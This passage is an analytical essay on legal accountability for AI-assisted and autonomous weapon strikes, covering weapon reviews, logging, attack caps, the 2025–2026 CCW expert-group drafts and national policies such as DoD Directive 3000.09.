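"Outdated intelligence" can protect people in the same way. The phrase makes the strike sound like a technical problem with files, when someone was responsible for keeping those files current and someone else for checking them. The United States gave much the same explanation for a strike that involved no AI, its 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The embassy had moved, the databases had its old address, and an intelligence officer who doubted the target had failed to stop the attack. The CIA later dismissed one mid-level employee and reprimanded six others.

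Putting all the blame on human analysts can excuse the officials who bought a fast targeting system without speeding up the checks on its data. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a career field that the military had allowed to wither for two decades.

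### How much of the deniability came from autonomy

In Kunduz and Kabul, American forces killed 52 people by mistake and no one went to prison. This was mainly because the law tolerates honest mistakes, which is Heller's point about human error, and autonomy played no part. The tolerance was probably deserved in Kunduz, since a crew that knew it was firing on a hospital would have been very unlikely to send the coordinates to headquarters first.

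Self-investigation is a bigger problem than the rule itself. Whether a mistake was honest depends on what particular people knew, and in these cases the military judged what its own members knew from its own records. Outsiders cannot check that judgment while the records remain secret. MSF and the *New York Times* could correct official accounts of who had died, but neither could establish what had been on an analyst's screen.

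In the Minab case, secrecy has mattered more than any machine. The attempt to deny carrying out the strike failed within days because the missile was distinctive and videos of the base were public. Those involved can still deny what they knew, because the Pentagon holds the target entry, the warnings and the vetting records, as well as the inquiry that could show who saw them. Each month of delay also makes it easier for those involved to move to other posts or say they no longer remember.

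An older case suggests that automation can contribute to a mistake without changing who is held responsible. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Crootof, the ship's combat system had labelled the plane as a fighter, and the crew trusted the label despite data that contradicted it. The Navy punished nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families, without admitting liability.

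AI could still make matters worse, partly by increasing the number of strikes. Suppose that one in every 200 entries in a target database describes a building that civilians have since taken over, and that reviewers miss every such entry. An army that strikes 300 targets should expect one or two disasters like Minab. If software helps it strike 3,000, it should expect 15, even if the software makes no errors of its own.

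The other reason concerns evidence. Investigators in Kunduz could ask the crew why they had thought the hospital was their target and compare the answers with recordings from the aircraft. Bo warns that when an AI system has contributed to a decision, it may be much harder to trace what went wrong, and classification is already a common obstacle. If Maven had ranked the school highly and a reviewer had approved it because of the ranking, even an honest reviewer might have had nothing useful to tell an investigator.

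## Records, weapon reviews and treaty rules

If investigators learn nothing useful from the officer who approved a target, they can still consult any records that were kept. Before an attack, an army can write down how a weapon performed in tests, who authorised its use and within what limits. It can also build the weapon to store what its sensors detect. Lawyers, diplomats and campaigners have proposed making such steps compulsory, so that someone is answerable for an autonomous weapon before it is used.

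### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, explains that reviewers need test results on the weapon's accuracy, reliability and foreseeable effects, and that a review may lead to restrictions on its use.

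A weapon review mainly weakens the defence "I could not have known". The colonel's truck-hunting munitions erred in 2% of attacks in open country and about 15% in a town, but she had only the 2% figure. A reviewer who asked where that figure came from could have approved the munitions for open country only. If the colonel had then used them in the town, she would have been ignoring a written restriction.

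But states review their own weapons, and Article 36 does not require them to publish the results. Malik and colleagues write that no state has publicly disclosed a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate told the CCW expert group in September 2026 that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some of its parties have none.

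Software updates can change a weapon after its review. In the same debate, Britain proposed a new review whenever a modification has a "material" impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. That threshold is sensible, but the army that wrote the update would decide whether the update met it.

It can also be unclear what the reviewers should examine. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari describes networks in which one sensor spots a possible target, software elsewhere validates it and a third device attacks, and these roles change with circumstances. It may not be possible to know in advance which combination will make up the weapon. Sari thinks states may therefore have to review equipment that is not a weapon, merely because it could feed data to one. Such reviews would be a burden, but the fault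 behind a bad strike might well lie in that equipment. Reviewing each component alone would also reveal little about how the components behave together.

### Miller's three design requirements

Many states and campaigners want autonomous weapons to remain under "meaningful human control". The United States has objected that the phrase is ambiguous. Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes to define it as the control a commander needs to carry out her existing legal duties. She controls the operation, though not every shot her soldiers fire. A weapon's design should therefore allow commanders to understand what it can and cannot do, to limit at least when and where it operates, and to investigate why it did something unexpected.

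He illustrates this with a hypothetical weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes other things for them slightly more often than a human would. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks. That would free her attack helicopters for the towns, where pilots are better than the weapon at telling enemy forces from civilians. Nearer the towns, she might also need to mark hospitals and crowded districts as no-fire areas. If the risk were still too great, she would need a human to supervise the weapon.

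An enemy could jam the link to that human, so Miller wants supervised weapons to let the commander decide beforehand what happens if the link fails. If the law requires supervision in the circumstances, the commander must set the weapon to stop attacking when the link fails. A commander whose weapon lacks such a setting should plan as if nobody will be supervising it.

These choices leave a record of what a human decided, which helps to answer the claim that "the system chose". Malik and colleagues point out that a commander may authorise an autonomous system long before it acts, which lets her disclaim knowledge of its particular actions. A time limit on the system's operation shortens that interval. The record should name the person who set the target profile, the area and the time limit, because naming only the operator who pressed the launch button will make that operator a scapegoat.

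Limits on the number of attacks can also force a commander to learn of a weapon's errors. Suppose that the colonel's authorisation had covered 20 attacks instead of 300, and that she could renew it only after her staff had reviewed the video. At an error rate of 15%, they would have had an 82% chance of finding at least two wrong trucks, compared with only 6% if the tested rate of 2% had been correct. She would probably have had good reason to stop after about three errors, whereas the full campaign would be expected to produce about 45. But the cap works only if the review is real. An officer who had to renew her authorisation fifteen times in an afternoon might give each renewal as little thought as the Israeli officer B. said he gave to each target.

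### Logs

Investigators need more than the authorising commander's name to explain why an autonomous weapon struck a plumber's truck. They need the software version, the target profile, the sensor images, the confidence level the software assigned to its choice, and any command to abort.

In a 2022 report for SIPRI, Bo and colleagues identified four obstacles to tracing responsibility. States disagree about what the law requires of people who use autonomous weapons. The weapons' unpredictable behaviour reopens old disputes about punishing risk-taking. Many people share the work, and it remains unclear what a responsible chain of command looks like in that case. Finally, opaque software makes evidence harder to collect and assess, although digital logs and audits could make it easier to link particular conduct to individuals.

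They recommend that states work out who should do what and when, share information on how they review weapons and investigate incidents, and agree on concrete limits. They also suggest that states identify technical features that affect how easily investigators can trace responsibility to humans. This suggestion deserves more attention because it could lead to a rule against weapons that keep no record.

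The CCW's amended protocol on landmines, which the United States and Russia have both accepted, already obliges parties to record where they lay mines. The main purpose is to allow the mines' removal, but the rule is also a precedent for states agreeing to keep records of weapons that explode without a further human decision.

Logs are least useful when a government denies carrying out an attack, because it can build the weapon without memory to store them or program the weapon to erase them. Logs are more useful when an officer denies knowledge, since they can show which warnings reached her headquarters and whether she opened them. They could also clear an officer who made an honest mistake. In either case the army holds the logs, and the Minab inquiry shows how long it can withhold such evidence.

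### Investigating the first accident

Miller, like Heller, denies that unforeseeable failures are a loophole unique to autonomous weapons. Like Spadaro, he thinks that only the first failure can excuse the commander. The commander must then report it, and someone with the necessary expertise must investigate.

But software can keep failing in new ways, so a second accident may be as unforeseeable as the first. Miller partly addresses this by requiring that investigators be able to find out why the software acted as it did. If they cannot, he thinks commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. This is his most demanding requirement, and it would rule out many uses of a weapon that runs on opaque machine learning.

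He is less convincing when he writes that a commander may be criminally liable for failing to investigate an unforeseen accident. Under the Orić judgment, command responsibility requires a guilty subordinate, and a malfunction alone does not make a subordinate guilty. Unless the accident involved a crime, an American officer who ignored it would be more likely to face a charge of dereliction of duty.

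### Notifying a legislature

Most of these measures leave the evidence inside the armed force, but Malik and colleagues propose sending some of it to a legislative oversight committee. A government would have to notify the committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber system that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the targets and the foreseeable collateral effects, and confirm that officials had established who was deploying and commanding the system and had assessed proportionality. The committee would later publish a redacted summary.

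The committee could also question the people who had reviewed the deployment in closed session. Several witnesses would find it hard to sustain a false account under repeated questioning, whereas a false written notice is easy to produce. Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this idea.

A comparison of oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these committees access to secrets often exclude particular operations still under way. India's defence committee has no statutory right to classified operational briefings. Most of these countries would therefore have to change their laws before their oversight bodies could receive the notice.

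The proposal concerns cyber weapons, but a legislature could extend it to munitions. It would work best against a minister who denies making a decision, since another branch of government would hold a dated account of it. It would do much less to expose a colonel, because one notice might cover a deployment with thousands of strikes. Legislators may also prefer not to learn about an operation, because they would then share responsibility for it.

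### The December 2025 draft

The CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) spent three years on a draft that its members called the rolling text. The December 2025 version (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) has five numbered parts, called boxes. Box III covers prohibitions and human control, Box IV covers reviews, testing and training, and Box V covers responsibility.

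Under Box III, states should operate the weapons within a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. They should also limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and prevent the weapons from significantly changing their own missions without human intervention. Under Box V, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure individual accountability and have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations.

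| Measure | Wording in December 2025 | Denial it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| No use if the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | "prohibited" | Knowledge |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | "should" | Knowledge and decision |
| Legal review, testing and training | "should", in addition to existing duties | Knowledge |
| Responsible human chain of command | "should" in Box III, "must" in Box V | Decision |
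| Responsibility stays with states and people | Stated as a principle | Decision |
| Internal investigation and reporting | "must" | Knowledge |
| Logs that allow reconstruction | Absent | Knowledge and, if the log survives, authorship |

None of these measures would do much to identify an unmarked drone. The principle about machines holds people responsible for "their decisions", so a commander can accept it and still argue that her only decision was to launch. She can be accountable for launching a weapon she could not control, so Stop Killer Robots (2026) overstated the point when it told the group, in a statement on Box V, that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. But a court would find it easier to judge a commander who had kept control.

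### What changed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report kept the principle of human control, though the phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

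Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and narrowed its scope from international law in general to the laws of war. Human Rights Watch blames the United States and Russia, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

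The wording on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability also disappeared. It was added in a draft after the December text, and several states welcomed it during the final week. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a further draft dated 3 September, one day before the adoption.

Removing the word "traceable" mattered less for identifying a culprit than the word might suggest. Britain's delegate explained that it generally refers to reconstructing a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs, not to finding an accountable decision-maker. She wanted to keep only "explainable". Australia wanted systems to be "adequately" predictable and explainable, so that people could exercise informed judgment. Either version would have given investigators a better argument for demanding technical records than the final text does. The group's chair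 later said the final text still requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, but an army could meet that requirement before a strike without keeping any records for a later inquiry.

The text seems to have become stronger in one respect, its treatment of legal reviews. The December draft listed them under "should", although Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that Article 36 already makes them obligatory for the Protocol's parties. Just before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate referred to the paragraph on reviews as one of those that use "must".

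### What "must" and "should" would require

Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, also said that "must" only reflects duties each state already has, according to a United Nations transcript of its statement. The delegate added that the text's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard, and that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. On that reading, a state with no duty to review its weapons did not acquire one by accepting text under which it "must" review them.

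The report is not a treaty, so neither its "must" nor its "should" adds a legal duty. If states turned it into a binding protocol, each "must" would become an obligation for those that joined, while each "should" would remain a recommendation. A member state without an investigation system would then be in breach even before anyone died. An officer would not become a criminal merely because her government had broken the protocol.

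Recommendations can still influence a court. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander's liability can depend on what the commander should have known. If 128 states have agreed that armies should limit the number of attacks, it will be harder for a government to argue that such a limit was impractical, or for a commander to argue that no reasonable officer would have thought of one.

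Peru suggested deleting "internal" from the duty to have effective internal mechanisms for investigation, and Ukraine argued that the duty is not solely a matter of domestic jurisdiction. Both were right to see a problem in that word, because an internal inquiry can go unpublished, as the American inquiry into the Minab strike has.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. JURIST reports that the states gave the expert group a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They postponed deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

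The United States favoured voluntary norms and maintains that existing law is sufficient. Miller recounts its argument that the important question is whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Russia also opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate argued that existing law applies fully, that there is no convincing case for further prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. He accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose the form of that control.

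Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a treaty. They argued that the drafters of the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria's delegate warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

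The Red Cross also wants binding rules, and regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate them. Its reason, given in ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that users of these weapons probably will not know who or what they will strike, or when and where. Russia is right that existing law applies to such users, but some of that law, including command responsibility, depends on what a person knew, so a weapon that leaves its users ignorant makes those rules harder to enforce.

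### Directives and contracts

While the talks continue, most of the detailed rules are national. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Both versions require designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 text also requires weapons to stay within the time and area their commanders intend or, if they cannot, to stop or seek operator input. It calls for methods and data sources that staff can audit, which is close to the wording dropped in Geneva. But a defence secretary can rewrite the directive, and the deputy secretary can waive the special senior review when there is an urgent military need.

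Australia is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must review new weapons. It told the expert group in 2019 that it controls weapons in stages, from design and legal review to training, targeting rules and evaluation after use. Those stages produce records at many points, but they do not by themselves settle what an officer must do when she has ninety seconds to assess a recommendation, which was the complaint raised in the Australian Army's professional forum.

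A supplier can also impose limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on using Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could lawfully do. It declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

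Each side had a reasonable concern. A democracy should not leave the rules of war to a software company's terms of use, and a company should be free not to sell a product for a task it considers the product unfit for. But the company's refusal does little for accountability. It binds only one supplier, so an army can buy a model from another. The families of people killed in a strike could not enforce the refusal, and the contract would not identify the officer responsible for what the replacement model did.

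### A colonel who does not want to know

If the munition cannot launch without logging, and each authorisation expires after 20 attacks, the colonel cannot keep herself ignorant, and so protected, by switching off all reporting before her first launch in the town. Her staff must review the video before she can continue, and they will probably find two or more errors. If she renews the authorisation anyway, she has the information that the Yugoslavia tribunal's "had reason to know" test requires, and the decision is recorded under her name.

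She might still avoid a war crimes conviction. To convict her, the ICC would have to find a guilty subordinate, or find that she was virtually certain of hitting civilians, and the log would prove only that she knew of a 15% risk. The records would be much more useful to a prosecutor who could charge her with dereliction of duty or an offence of reckless deployment. Without a suitable offence, even a perfect log might not allow anyone to be punished.

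The measures also depend on people above the colonel. If her ministry buys munitions without logs, sets no cap and keeps its legal review secret, she can choose to remain ignorant. Under the December draft, the ministry would have gone against a recommendation (a "should") by setting no cap. It would also have breached a requirement (a "must") if an internal investigation cannot be "effective" without any data from the weapon. A claimant would have a good argument that it cannot, but the ministry could reply that the states had considered requiring traceability and had removed the word.
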